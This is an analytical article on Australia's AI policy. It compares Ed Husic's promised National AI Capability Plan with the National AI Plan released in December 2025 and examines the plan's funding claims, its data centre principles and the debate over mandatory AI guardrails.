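# Ed Husic's National AI Capability Plan and the National AI Plan that followed

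## What Husic announced in December 2024

On 16 December 2024, Australian minister Ed Husic promised a National AI Capability Plan, which the government expected to publish about a year later. The plan was to cover investment in artificial intelligence, Australia's strengths in AI research and industry, workforce skills and economic resilience. Husic left office before it was ready. The next minister, Tim Ayres, wanted something "broader, more expansive" and released it on 2 December 2025 as the National AI Plan.

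Husic was Minister for Industry and Science in Anthony Albanese's Labor government from 1 June 2022 to 12 May 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was responsible for writing the plan. Some federal AI programmes were already running. The previous government, under Scott Morrison, set up the National AI Centre in 2021 to coordinate the country's AI expertise. The AI Adopt Program, which began in 2023 according to a report on AI by the Australian Senate (2024), funds a network of centres that teach small and medium-sized businesses to use AI. The programme is small, worth $17 million according to Drastic News' *ARM Hub welcomes National AI Plan* (all sums are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise).

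The department had also been working on rules. In September 2024 it published *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which proposed mandatory guardrails. These would be legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, where a failure could seriously harm people's safety, rights or livelihoods. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a set of guidance, came out at the same time. The public had four weeks to comment on the guardrails, until 4 October, according to *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), a notice from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making. When Husic announced the capability plan in December, the government had not yet announced what it would do about the guardrails.

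### Four objectives and nine tasks

Husic promised the plan in the department's media release *An Australian-first AI Plan to boost capability*. It would have four objectives, with two or three tasks under each. The verbs used to describe them determine how much anyone could later hold the government to.

| Objective | Subject of the task | The undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Grow investment | How state and federal support schemes together help or hamper AI in Australia | Review |
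| | Private innovation and investment | Look for ways to boost |
| Strengthen AI capabilities | Research and innovation strengths in universities and firms | Identify |
| | New areas of comparative advantage, such as agriculture, mining and renewable energy | Explore |
| Boost AI skills | AI literacy, new skills, training and retraining | Work to accelerate |
| | Workers' chances to reskill throughout a career | Ensure |
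| Secure economic resilience | Where Australia needs sovereign capability or infrastructure | Identify |
| | AI and digital inclusion | Consider opportunities and risks |
| | Experiences and rights of communities and workers | Be informed by |

Six of the nine tasks are promises to find something out, which the department could keep by writing a competent report, even if nothing changed afterwards. The last item in the table is a rule about how to write the plan. The promise to "work to accelerate" literacy commits the government to effort, but doesn't specify how much literacy should improve or by when. Only one task, making sure that workers can reskill, specifies a result, and Husic attached no programme, number or date to it.

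Some of the inquiries were still substantive. The review of support schemes acknowledged that existing programmes might be getting in the way, which governments don't usually concede about their own spending. The task on sovereign capability raised the question of which skills, computing facilities, data or models Australia should control itself rather than obtain from abroad. The decision would involve large costs, but Husic did not hint at what it should be.

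Husic explained more of his reasoning on television that day. In the department's transcript, *Interview with Tom Connell, Sky News*, he called the objectives "four core ingredients" and said they were meant to address Australia's difficulty in turning its AI research into an industry. The research itself was good, he said, and representatives of the chipmaker Nvidia had just told him so. Connell asked how a Labor minister would reconcile AI with unionised workforces. Husic replied that he often told industry it could not bring in technology "all of a sudden" without thinking about the effect on staff, and that the plan would look at the impact on jobs, which is roughly what its tasks on reskilling and workers' rights involve.

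The department's own note on the plan lists the same four objectives but leaves out universities, the three example industries and digital inclusion. The media release gives a fuller account of what Husic promised, so it is the fairer one to measure the result against.

### Money, timetable and the trip to Singapore

The release contained no new money. Husic pointed to $1 billion that the government had already committed to critical technologies, of which AI is only one, through the National Reconstruction Fund, a public investment fund. He also cited the Research and Development Tax Incentive, which had supported nearly $500 million worth of projects in AI, computer vision and machine learning in 2022–23. That figure is the value of the projects, not their cost to the budget.

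None of this money was new, though that was easy to miss. Connell opened the Sky interview by telling viewers that "an amount's been announced today", a billion dollars, and asked whether so little could compete with Silicon Valley. Husic answered the question about competing but didn't correct the suggestion that the money was new. Six weeks later, in the department's *Press conference announcing Australia's new Chief Scientist*, he spoke explicitly of using "the billion in critical tech funding that exists" in the fund.

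Husic promised both a targeted and a public consultation, with delivery "towards the end of 2025". He gave no dates for either consultation and did not mention a discussion paper or a draft. Startup Daily's *After 2 years of talking about how important AI is* (2024) pointed out that an election was due within six months and that Labor was behind in the polls, so the government might lose office before the plan was finished. Abbott (2024), in *Australia Unveils National AI Plan to Boost Investment and Capabilities*, made the same point more mildly. Husic had in effect promised work that the next government would have to deliver. Labor won and delivered the plan on schedule, though the department's note on the finished document mentions only targeted consultation.

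Husic made the announcement from Singapore. The evening before, Mizen (2024) reported in the *Australian Financial Review* article *Husic Seeks Australian Advantage in AI; Industry Calls for Faster Progress* that Husic would make it there while signing an agreement on AI cooperation. According to *Singapore and Australia Expand Cooperation on AI with New Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), published by Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, Husic and his counterpart, Josephine Teo, signed the agreement there on 16 December.

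Husic announced the agreement with Singapore on the same day as the capability plan, but in a separate media release, the department's *Australia and Singapore secure AI cooperation*. That release is mostly about safety and does not mention the plan. It covers joint safety research, the international network of AI safety institutes, and Husic's argument that AI "needs to be trusted" before its benefits can arrive. The release on the plan leaves out Singapore and discusses safety in two short paragraphs near the end, where Husic wrote that the plan "complements" the government's work on safe and responsible adoption.

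### The economic figures

Husic based his case for the plan on a forecast that by 2030 AI and automation would add "up to $600 billion a year" to the country's gross domestic product (GDP). He gave no source, but the figure can be traced to the consultancy McKinsey. The Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* includes evidence from the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which credited a McKinsey study with finding that adopting AI and automation could add between $170 billion and $600 billion to GDP by 2030.

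The $600 billion figure is the top of a range whose bottom is less than a third as high. The government had used the full range twice that year. Higgins and Pettigrove found it in the January 2024 interim response on AI regulation, and Tech Monitor (2024) reported it again when the guardrails proposal came out in September. By December the government was giving only the higher figure, preceded by "up to". Journalists then dropped those words too. Abbott wrote of "the $600 billion boost to GDP" that the government expected from AI.

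The number also covers automation other than AI. A 2023 government discussion paper, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, described McKinsey's subject as "automation, including AI". Husic mentioned automation in his release too, but did not say how much of the gain would require AI.

The $600 billion is best read as an upper limit for automation of every kind. In September 2024 the government had cited a Tech Council of Australia estimate, reprinted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction*, that generative AI alone could contribute $45 billion to $115 billion a year by 2030. The top of that range is below the bottom of McKinsey's, but generative AI is only part of AI and the two studies used different methods, so one estimate should not be subtracted from the other. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic research body, later estimated that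 AI would raise productivity by at least 2.3 per cent over a decade, or $116 billion in extra GDP. Citing that work, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations warned that such estimates are "highly uncertain".

The counts of firms and investment are firmer, though each depends on a definition that Husic left out. He said around 650 AI companies had headquarters in Australia. That figure is probably based on a count by CSIRO, the national science agency, which found 544 in 2023. CSIRO's *Lifting the curtain on Australia's AI ecosystem* defines AI companies as those that exist to make and sell AI products and services, which excludes the far larger number that only use AI. A 2025 recount used a broader definition, companies "developing or adopting" AI, and reached 1,533, though IDM's *Melbourne Beats Sydney as Australia's AI Capital* attributes part of the rise to better data collection.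 Neither total measures the companies' size.

The $7 billion is foreign investment in Australian AI technologies over the five years to 2023, or about $1.4 billion a year. It shows that foreign investors saw value in the companies, but it may also mean that part of the industry passed into foreign ownership. That would be somewhat at odds with the document's interest in where Australia needs sovereign capability. The $2 billion is venture capital, money for young companies in return for a stake, invested in Australian AI applications in 2023 alone. Husic did not say whether the two sums overlap. A foreign venture fund's investment in 2023 could belong in both, so adding them could count some money twice.

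Other estimates of venture capital are much lower. The Council on Competitiveness' *Artificial Intelligence in Australia Factsheet* puts it at just over $520 million in 2024, up 25 per cent, which implies about $416 million for 2023. Even if those are US dollars, the 2023 figure is less than a third of Husic's $2 billion. The compilers probably differed in what they counted as an AI company, and the gap is too wide to treat the $2 billion as an established fact.

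### Was it "Australian-first"?

The phrase in the title is wrong if it means that no Australian government had done this before. Christian Porter, then industry minister, released an AI plan in 2021. The department's *Action plan positions Australia to be a global leader in artificial intelligence* (2021) called it "Australia's first Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan". The plan came with $124.1 million, of which $53.8 million went to the National AI Centre and associated bodies, $33.7 million to pilot projects with business, $24.7 million to a graduate programme and $12 million to regional grants. Porter had also consulted on the plan, and he mentioned around 90 submissions in his launch speech, which is on the department's website.

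The phrase can also mean putting Australia first, and Abbott took it that way, as describing an approach to growing the local industry. Husic did not use it again in the body of the release, so either reading is possible. His comment to Sky about coordinating the country's AI effort is harder to defend: "No government's really thought deeply about how to do it." Porter's plan may have been shallow, but it had a budget and created a body whose stated job was coordination. Husic's own release listed that body's introductory AI course among the work his plan would build on.

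Husic's plan included a question about sovereign capability and a review of whether government schemes were hindering AI, neither of which was among the priorities Porter announced. But in December 2024 these were topics for study, whereas the 2021 document was complete and funded when it was released.

### "Simply too long to wait"

"This is something business is calling for and we're delivering," Husic said in the release. The Australian Information Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, had long wanted a funded national strategy alongside the work on guardrails. Its chief executive, Simon Bush, welcomed the plan as a step from "AI laggard to AI leader". He supported the work on guardrails but objected to the timetable. Inside Small Business' *National AI Capability Plan for Australia unveiled* has the fullest version of his response.

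The association expected that if the work finished at the end of 2025, the government would respond only after the 2026 budget, and funding would have to wait until the 2027 budget. Bush argued that this was "simply too long to wait in the fast-moving AI landscape". He asked for delivery by July 2025 so the government could consider the recommendations in its mid-year budget update.

The forecast of 2027 assumes that the plan would be a review, with recommendations that ministers would answer later. But Husic had promised a plan, and a government that published its own plan in December could fund it in the following budget. The release is vague enough to support either reading, though the department's record favoured the first. Startup Daily noted that the government had received a review of diversity in science and technology in February 2024 and had still not responded ten months later.

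Complaints about the plan's timetable grew in late January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that it claimed to have built for a fraction of what American laboratories spend. In Information Age's *What DeepSeek's rise could mean for Australian AI*, the Tech Council, whose members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, supported the plan but said Australia "cannot wait" until the end of 2025 and wanted any related investment brought forward too. Riley was harsher in *Government exposed by lack of action on AI*, writing that the timetable had looked "ponderously slow" from the start and that Donald Trump had just given American officials 180 days to produce a national AI strategy. His larger criticism was that Husic had spent two years on regulating risk and had recognised the opportunity late.

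Husic did not change the date. At the press conference that week, he cited the plan, the 650 companies and the existing billion dollars as evidence that the government was already acting. He answered the charge about regulation by saying that the "handbrake" on AI in Australia was people's lack of confidence and trust in the technology. If that is right, safety rules help adoption. Riley reported that industry now saw it differently: companies had supported guardrails at first, but the long wait to learn what they would contain was itself putting businesses off.

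Husic began consulting on the plan the day after the press conference, when he met what his office described as "leading corporate users of AI and unions". His office would not tell Riley who attended or what they discussed.

Anton van den Hengel, a professor at the University of Adelaide and chief scientist of its machine learning institute, was more concerned with what Australia should build than with the timing. He told Information Age that the country still needed its own large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. The main purpose would be to train people who could build one and "pivot quickly" to whatever came next, and owning the model would be a side benefit. On that view, the sovereign capability worth paying for is mostly skill, which Husic had listed under a different objective.

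## What the government delivered in December 2025

Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost his ministerial post within days for factional reasons. Labor's factions share out ministerial posts roughly according to their numbers in parliament. After the election, the Victorian Right claimed another post, and the New South Wales Right, to which Husic belonged, had to give one up. Husic publicly blamed Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and a leader of the Victorian Right.

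Tim Ayres took over as Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, and Andrew Charlton became assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources kept writing the plan, and the two ministers released it as the *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December 2025.

Husic had promised both targeted and public consultation. In a note added to its web page on the day of the release, the department wrote that it had conducted "targeted consultation", including with industry, unions and civil society, but it did not mention a public round. The plan does not describe its own consultation, and its reference list includes no submissions. The department probably never held a public round for this plan, since one usually produces a discussion paper, as the round on guardrails did in 2024. Porter's 2021 plan had more public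 input on record, with about 90 submissions.

### Three goals and nine actions

The 37-page plan has three goals, each with three actions. To "capture the opportunities", the government would build digital infrastructure, back Australian AI capability and attract investment. To "spread the benefits", it would help organisations adopt AI, train and support workers, and improve public services. The actions under "keep Australians safe" cover harms, responsible business practice and international rules.

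Husic's four objectives correspond roughly to the first five actions. The government's plan adds public services, safety and diplomacy, so Ayres was right to call his version broader. But much of the added material describes work that had already begun. The plan for AI in the public service, for example, had come out three weeks earlier. The law firm White & Case described the national plan as "big ambitions, but light on details" in the full title of *Australia's National AI Plan*. Startup Daily's *The Australian government releases DIY National AI Plan* noted that the details of how businesses would get help were mostly in separate programmes.

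The main new measure for capability was an "AI Accelerator", a funding round of the Cooperative Research Centres program, which pays for partnerships between businesses and researchers. The government would also write national principles for data centres and move the AI Adopt Program into the National AI Centre. Much of the text makes no firm commitment, and many of the other undertakings are to "explore" or "consider" something. The publication opens with a disclaimer, probably standard legal wording, that it "does not indicate commitment by the Commonwealth to a particular course of action".

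### Husic's nine tasks, one year later

| Husic's task | What the National AI Plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review how state and federal support schemes help or hamper AI | A list of federal programmes, without an assessment of them | Left out |
| Look for ways to boost private innovation and investment | The AI Accelerator, help with project approvals, promotion to foreign investors | Done |
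| Identify research and innovation strengths | Publication figures and examples of successful firms | Partly done |
| Explore new areas of comparative advantage | Four favoured sectors, and the idea of exporting computing power | Partly done |
| Work to accelerate AI literacy and training | Existing training programmes and further workforce planning | Partly done |
| Ensure workers can reskill throughout a career | Advice to employers, and talks with unions and business | Further work |
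| Identify where Australia needs sovereign capability or infrastructure | A survey of computing capacity, still under way, and an open question about Australian models | Further work |
| Consider opportunities and risks for digital inclusion | Figures on who is missing out, and measures for some of those groups | Done |
| Be informed by the experiences and rights of communities and workers | Targeted consultation, and a long passage on workers' rights | Partly done |

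Of the six inquiries among these tasks, the government finished two, on private investment and digital inclusion.

The review of support schemes is the only task with no real counterpart in the plan, and it was the one most likely to embarrass ministers. Moving AI Adopt into the National AI Centre may reduce some overlap, and the government also undertook to work with the states on barriers to data centre approvals, but neither measure involves checking whether existing grants and tax breaks work.

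The government named healthcare, agriculture, resources and advanced manufacturing as Australia's strengths. Husic's examples had been agriculture, mining and renewable energy. The plan mentions renewable energy mainly as a source of power for data centres. It gives little evidence for the four sectors. The evidence for healthcare is largely the work of one Sydney company, Harrison.ai, whose software reads chest X-rays for South Australia's public imaging service. The plan also says Australia produces 1.9 per cent of the world's AI research publications, "far exceeding" its share of global population and GDP. That is true of population, but Australia's share of global GDP is only slightly lower, at around 1.6 per cent at market exchange rates.

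The Tech Policy Design Institute, a think tank, later did a more systematic version of this task. For *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026), assessors rated Australia on 103 capabilities, from raw materials upwards. They judged how mature each capability was, how much control or secure access Australia had, and how scarce it was worldwide, then combined the ratings into a score for "agency", the country's power to shape its own AI future. Australia scored very high on eight capabilities, including critical minerals, medical data and geospatial data, according to Salivio (2026), in *Australia has high AI agency in eight capabilities*. This gives some support to the choice of resources and healthcare. But Australia's very high scores in those areas were for minerals and data, whereas the government claimed an edge in finished AI products.

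The institute also compared its ratings with the plan and found that the plan's "strategic silences" tended to be in areas where Australia was weak. It cautioned that not every omission was a gap, since a country of Australia's size cannot lead in everything. That is a reasonable defence of a selective plan, but Ayres and Charlton did not say which fields they had decided to leave to others.

The skills measures are mostly programmes that were already running, such as postgraduate scholarships and short courses at public training colleges. Two departments would "explore ways" to give students AI skills and credentials. The plan replaced Husic's one firm undertaking, to ensure that workers could reskill, with a statement that employers "should support workers" to get training. It does not entitle workers to training or require employers to provide it. The government did promise to examine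 whether workplace relations rules were adequate for AI, and to involve unions.

Josh Griggs, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society (ACS), a professional body, welcomed the plan but wanted "a greater focus on skills investment", according to ACS's *Australia's New National AI Plan*. In comments Scimex collected, Babak Abedin of Macquarie University approved of the attention to AI literacy but said earlier digital education in schools had been slow and fragmented. Joseph Davis of the University of Sydney thought the proposals on workers' rights were good.

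Nearly a year later, parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was still describing the same problems. The committee began as an opposition initiative that the government agreed to support, according to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*. In its final report, which Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered in November 2026, the committee found that small businesses wanted to use AI more but lacked money and capacity. It also heard that staff often felt managers had imposed AI on them. It recommended consulting workers earlier and giving small firms more help.

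The plan covered digital inclusion more fully. It reported that 29 per cent of regional organisations were adopting AI, compared with 40 per cent of those in cities. About one in five Australians, and around 40 per cent of First Nations people, were digitally excluded. The government pointed to a support hub and a network of mentors for First Nations people. Husic had promised only to consider digital inclusion, so this promise was easier to keep than most.

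### How much of the money was new

| Item | Amount | New in December 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants from four public funding schemes | Over $362 million | No |
| Next Generation Graduates Program | $47 million | No |
| Strengthening the "AI ecosystem", including a larger National AI Centre | $39.9 million | No |
| AI Adopt Program | $17 million | No; the department cited the programme in 2024 |
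| Critical technologies, through the National Reconstruction Fund | $1 billion | No; Husic cited it in 2024 |
| AI activities registered for the Research and Development Tax Incentive | $950 million over two years | No; Husic cited the first year |
| AI Safety Institute | $29.9 million | Yes, announced a week earlier |
| AI Accelerator | No amount given | A new round of an existing programme |

The first four items make up the "more than $460 million" that the plan describes as existing funding. Research grants account for over three-quarters of it. The plan doesn't state which years the total covers, so it can't be converted to an annual figure. Some of the money may date back to Porter's 2021 plan, which funded similar items.

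The only new sum was for the AI Safety Institute. Ayres and Charlton's launch release, *National AI Plan*, put no figure on the AI Accelerator. Sue Keay, director of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, counted "zero new dollars of investment", according to ChannelNews' *Is The New National AI Plan Right For Australia?*. She compared this with the $112 billion she said South Korea, a slightly smaller economy, was pledging. Her count leaves out the safety institute, but the plan identifies no new money for research, skills or computing.

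The $1 billion for critical technologies could still bring in new investment, because the National Reconstruction Fund buys stakes in companies. The plan gives one example, a $32 million investment in Harrison.ai in January 2025.

Several figures appear to show growth since Husic's announcement but measure different things. The $950 million under the tax incentive covers two years, while the nearly $500 million in his release covers one. If the department counted the same kinds of project both times, the second year was about as large as the first. The plan's count of "more than 1,500" companies probably comes from the broader 2025 recount, so it can't be compared with Husic's 650. Investment appears to have fallen, from the $2 billion in venture capital he cited for 2023 to $700 million of private investment in AI firms for 2024, which is another reason to doubt the $2 billion.

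The plan omits the McKinsey estimate of up to $600 billion a year. The largest figure is now "more than $100 billion", the amount to which companies' announced investments in data centres could grow. The plan lists three of these investments: $5 billion from Microsoft, $20 billion from Amazon, and an initial $4.5 billion from Firmus, an Australian company, that could grow to $73.3 billion. Most of the $100 billion therefore depends on Firmus expanding as much as it hopes to. According to the launch release, the government has "already catalysed" these investments, but Microsoft announced its share in October 2023, two years before the plan was released.

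Firmus was still expanding in October 2026. It planned to list on the stock exchange that month, valued at about $44 billion, according to The Queenslander's *Tech companies fight to convince Aussies of benefits* (2026). It had also just fallen out with its partner CDC, another data centre company that the plan presents as a success, and the two would work separately.

### No targets

In their foreword to the plan, Ayres and Charlton wrote that success would "rightly be measured by how widely the benefits of AI are shared". The department would track progress through a "flexible, evidence-based approach", using official statistics, labour market reports, and the National AI Centre's surveys of AI adoption and of the industry.

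These sources are usable, but the plan sets no target for any of them. It doesn't commit the government to publish progress reports or to review the plan by a particular date. The government could easily have used the adoption figures as a baseline, for instance by committing to halve the 11-point gap between city and regional organisations by 2028. Without such a target, readers can tell whether adoption has risen, but not whether it has risen enough or whether the plan contributed.

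### Computing power and Australian models

The government left open most of Husic's question about sovereign capability. It was assessing computing capacity to find gaps and guide later investment. It was also "considering the role" of models developed in Australia, which might reflect local culture and reduce risks to data security.

Keay told Scimex that the gaps in computing had been obvious for years and that other countries had been building capacity since at least 2018. Chennupati Jagadish, president of the Australian Academy of Science, welcomed the AI Accelerator but said the plan had concrete actions only on data centres. He wanted the survey to lead to a ten-year strategy and investment plan for advanced computing. A data centre in Australia doesn't by itself give Australian universities computing time, because its owner may sell all of it to foreign customers. ACS listed investment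 in high-performance computing among the plan's highlights, but the survey is the only measure the plan contains on that subject.

The firmest commitment was GovAI, a hosting service in Australia on which public agencies can build their own AI tools, which the government presented as an investment in "sovereign AI". By August 2026 the public service was adopting AI quickly, but partly by buying it from abroad. Middleton (2026) reported in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that it had a central AI portal and a chief AI officer in every department. It also had a service-wide licence for Copilot, the assistant made by the American company Microsoft.

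On models, the government turned towards foreign developers. In September 2026 Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reported that the country's cyber security chief was pressing Anthropic and OpenAI, two American frontier AI developers, to train models in Australia. The same month the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026). Its description of "sovereign AI capability" includes developing AI in Australia, partnering with leading AI firms and adopting AI across the economy. That is a much looser idea than a country controlling its own models, since a country that rented every model it used could meet two of the three parts.

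Local companies objected at parliamentary hearings in October. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported that they urged the government to build domestic capability "from the ground up" and not rely solely on American companies training models in Australia. They wanted the government to buy from Australian firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. Hendry wrote that a Senate committee held the hearings, but the date suggests it was the joint committee, which includes members of both houses.

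Two data centre companies made a related case in written submissions, which The Queenslander quoted. ResetData wanted enough infrastructure and skills under Australian ownership to run important systems when necessary, and warned that such capability "cannot be created quickly once it becomes urgent". Macquarie Technology argued that "physical location alone does not guarantee sovereign control". It wrote that the important questions were who controlled the model and whether Australia could count on access in a crisis. Both companies would profit from a preference for local suppliers, but Macquarie's point still holds, because a foreign owner or its government could withdraw a model that runs on a server in Sydney.

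Training by foreign companies could still build local skills if the companies employ Australians to do the work. Van den Hengel had thought building those skills was the main reason to develop an Australian model. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the joint committee's final report supported training frontier models in Australia, but with conditions on the companies and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The government had yet to respond.

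### From data centre principles to planned law

The plan's clearest next step concerned data centres. The government promised national principles for them on matters such as renewable energy and efficient cooling, and said projects that met the principles might get smoother approvals. Data centres used about 2 per cent of the power on Australia's main electricity grid in 2024, and the market operator expected their demand to triple by 2030.

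The plan's treatment of water drew some of the sharpest criticism. Sean Arisian of La Trobe University told Scimex that the plan had no binding targets or timelines for water efficiency. He said Sydney Water had indicated that data centres could need 250 megalitres a day by 2035, which might raise total demand on its system by nearly 20 per cent. The University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* called the plan "remarkably silent" on water. That is slightly unfair, because the plan acknowledges that conventional cooling can use tens of millions of litres a year, but it leaves the remedy to the principles and to the companies.

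The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the principles on 23 March 2026 as *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). The five expectations cover the national interest, energy, water, jobs and local capability. Developers should secure new clean power to offset their demand and pay their share of grid costs. The fifth expectation, which bears on the shortage of computing capacity, is that large providers should give Australian start-ups, researchers and charities access "on favourable terms" and station engineers and researchers in the country. Private companies would then supply some of what Keay had wanted the government to fund.

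The law would not require investors to comply with the expectations, but projects that fitted them would get priority in federal assessments, according to Capital Brief's *Australia sets national principles for AI data centre approvals*. The Australian Conservation Foundation liked the principles but wanted enforceable regulations, according to HVAC&R News' *Federal government releases data centre expectations*. Industry groups also broadly welcomed the principles but worried about gaps and unresolved details, according to IT Brief Australia's *Australian data centres welcome AI rules, seek clarity* (2026).

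The government moved to binding rules within four months. In a speech on 15 July, Albanese announced minimum requirements for large data centres. Middleton quoted him as saying, "We cannot revisit this issue after companies have built whatever they want." On 26 August the National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets state and territory leaders, backed mandatory standards built on the March expectations.

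Lawyers at Clayton Utz set out the likely terms in Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), *Nine governments, one rulebook*. Large data centre operators would have to add at least as much energy to the grid as they take from it and pay the full cost of their connections. They would also have to limit their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The federal government had wanted the power to come only from renewables, but it gave way to Queensland and the Northern Territory, which own power stations. The rules on where data centres may be built were the newest and least developed part.

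The government planned to legislate in early 2027. Before that, anyone could make a submission on the September paper, including on what companies should contribute to local skills and research in return for training AI in Australia. The National AI Plan seems to have had no such open consultation.

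## Mandatory guardrails: meant to accompany the plan, then left out

When Husic announced the capability plan in December 2024, the department had already consulted the public on the other half of his AI policy. Its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), published that September, listed ten duties. An organisation would have to:

1. publish an accountability process covering governance, staff capability and legal compliance
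2. run a risk management process
3. protect its AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
4. test models and systems before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure people can oversee a system and step in
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content
7. give affected people a way to challenge outcomes
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain
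9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance
10. assess and certify its own compliance, or have someone else do so.

The first nine guardrails also appear in the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, so a business that followed the standard would have done much of the work in advance. The tenth would require an organisation to show that a system complied before putting it on the market, and periodically afterwards, according to Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms*. The voluntary standard instead asks organisations to consult the people their systems affect.

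The department wanted the guardrails to bind both developers and deployers. A developer is anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models. A deployer is anyone who supplies or uses an AI system to provide a product or service, even if only inside their own organisation. A hospital that bought software to read its patients' scans would be a deployer, and the patients would have no duties. If the hospital retrained the software on those scans, it would probably count as a developer too.

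One of the two ways a system could count as high-risk was through its known or foreseeable uses. Organisations would judge these against principles covering the danger to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups and their cultures, and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law. They would also consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. The department gave parcel delivery, weather monitoring and traffic management as examples of low-risk uses that it wanted to leave alone. The harms it had in mind included discrimination against women by hiring software and the arrest of an innocent man because of facial recognition.

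That test is hard to apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, because nobody can list all their uses beforehand. MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* noted that the department asked whether the guardrails should cover every such model or only a riskier subset.

*The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer* (Husic, 2024) listed three ways to turn the guardrails into law, without choosing one. Parliament could write them into existing laws, one field at a time. It could pass framework legislation, which would set out the duties once and amend other laws to match. Or it could pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. Using existing laws would let regulators stay in fields they know, but a use of AI that fell between two regulators might escape both. An AI Act could close that gap but might duplicate duties that businesses already have.

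### What "complements" meant

The department's September paper helps explain what Husic meant by "complements" in its December release. In the paper, the department divided its AI policy into five pillars. The guardrails came under regulatory clarity, and support for industry came under a separate pillar called "Supporting AI capability". Under that pillar, the department undertook only to "continue to consider" how to help, and pointed to programmes it was already running. With his plan, Husic was in effect promising to add the measures that pillar lacked.

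The plan and the guardrails therefore had the same minister, department and much the same aim, but neither formally depended on the other. None of the plan's nine tasks involved the guardrails, and Husic gave a delivery date only for the plan. He could have linked the two, for instance by making grants conditional on following the voluntary standard, or by promising to introduce a bill when the plan came out. Because he did neither, his successor could drop the guardrails and still deliver a plan on time.

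### The argument from trust

Husic wanted both tracks because he thought safety rules would lead to more use of AI. In September 2024 he said that more people needed to use it, and "to do that we need to build trust". The argument is that Australians distrust AI, which slows adoption, and that binding rules would increase their trust and so help the industry grow.

There is good evidence that many Australians distrust AI. In a survey that the University of Melbourne and KPMG published in 2025, only 36 per cent of Australians were willing to trust it. Ayres also acknowledged the scepticism when a journalist asked about workers' fears, and attributed part of it to people's experience of earlier technologies, particularly social media.

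It is less clear that distrust holds back adoption. The department wrote in its September paper that low trust "is slowing adoption by businesses and organisations", but gave no evidence in that passage. In the same 2025 survey, half of Australians said they used AI regularly, so at least one in seven must have been using it while unwilling to trust it. The National AI Plan reports that Australia ranks third in the world for use of Claude, Anthropic's AI tool, after adjusting for population.

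Businesses may be more cautious than individuals, since they have customers to lose and can be sued. In the plan, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources cited research suggesting that uncertainty about liability makes businesses less confident and slows responsible innovation. This finding supports making the rules clearer, which either legislation or better guidance on existing law could do, more than it supports making them stricter.

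The claim that binding rules raise trust is the hardest to test. According to the September paper, the "overwhelming view" in submissions was that voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough in high-risk settings. But people who write submissions are not a random sample of the public, and people who want rules may not use AI more once they have them. Rules can also reassure people only if someone enforces them and the public notices.

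Even if rules do raise trust, they help growth only if the extra adoption is worth more than the cost of complying. The department also made an economic argument that doesn't depend on trust: if Australia's rules resembled those abroad, exporters could meet both more easily and the country would attract more foreign investors. That argument was stronger in 2024 than a year later, after Canada's proposed AI law, one of the department's examples, had lapsed in January 2025.

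### The argument for waiting

The Productivity Commission made the opposing case in August 2025, in its interim report *Harnessing data and digital technology*. It advised the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished checking where existing law fell short, and to treat AI-specific regulation as a last resort. The Commission argued that existing laws already deal with most of the harms AI can cause, and that new duties discourage investment.

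Some evidence supports the claim about existing law. The Treasury reviewed consumer law and found that Australians have the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. The government had also changed specific laws to deal with some harms, for example by making non-consensual deepfakes a crime.

But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had itself written in 2024 that the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. Jake Goldenfein, Christine Parker and eleven other academics agreed in a submission to the department. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the proposal "thoughtfully prepared" and noted its premise that current law might not adequately remedy some of the harms.

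Both sides could be partly right, because a law can apply to AI and still be hard to use. Discrimination law protects a job applicant whether a manager or a computer reads the application. But if nobody can trace how the software ranked the candidates, the applicant may be unable to prove discrimination. The department listed this opacity as a barrier to enforcement. The guardrails on keeping records and challenging outcomes would have made the existing right easier to use, even without creating a new one. A review limited to whether discrimination law covers hiring software would miss the difficulty of proving a case.

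The Commission's $116 billion estimate shows how much might depend on investment. It starts from a 2.3 per cent rise in multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. In an economy of about $2.7 trillion, that rise alone would be worth only about $62 billion. The Commission converted it into a rise of about 4.3 per cent in output per hour worked, which allows for the extra capital that firms would invest as they became more productive. The $116 billion appears to be 4.3 per cent of GDP, so it depends on firms making that investment and on total hours worked not falling as AI takes over some tasks.

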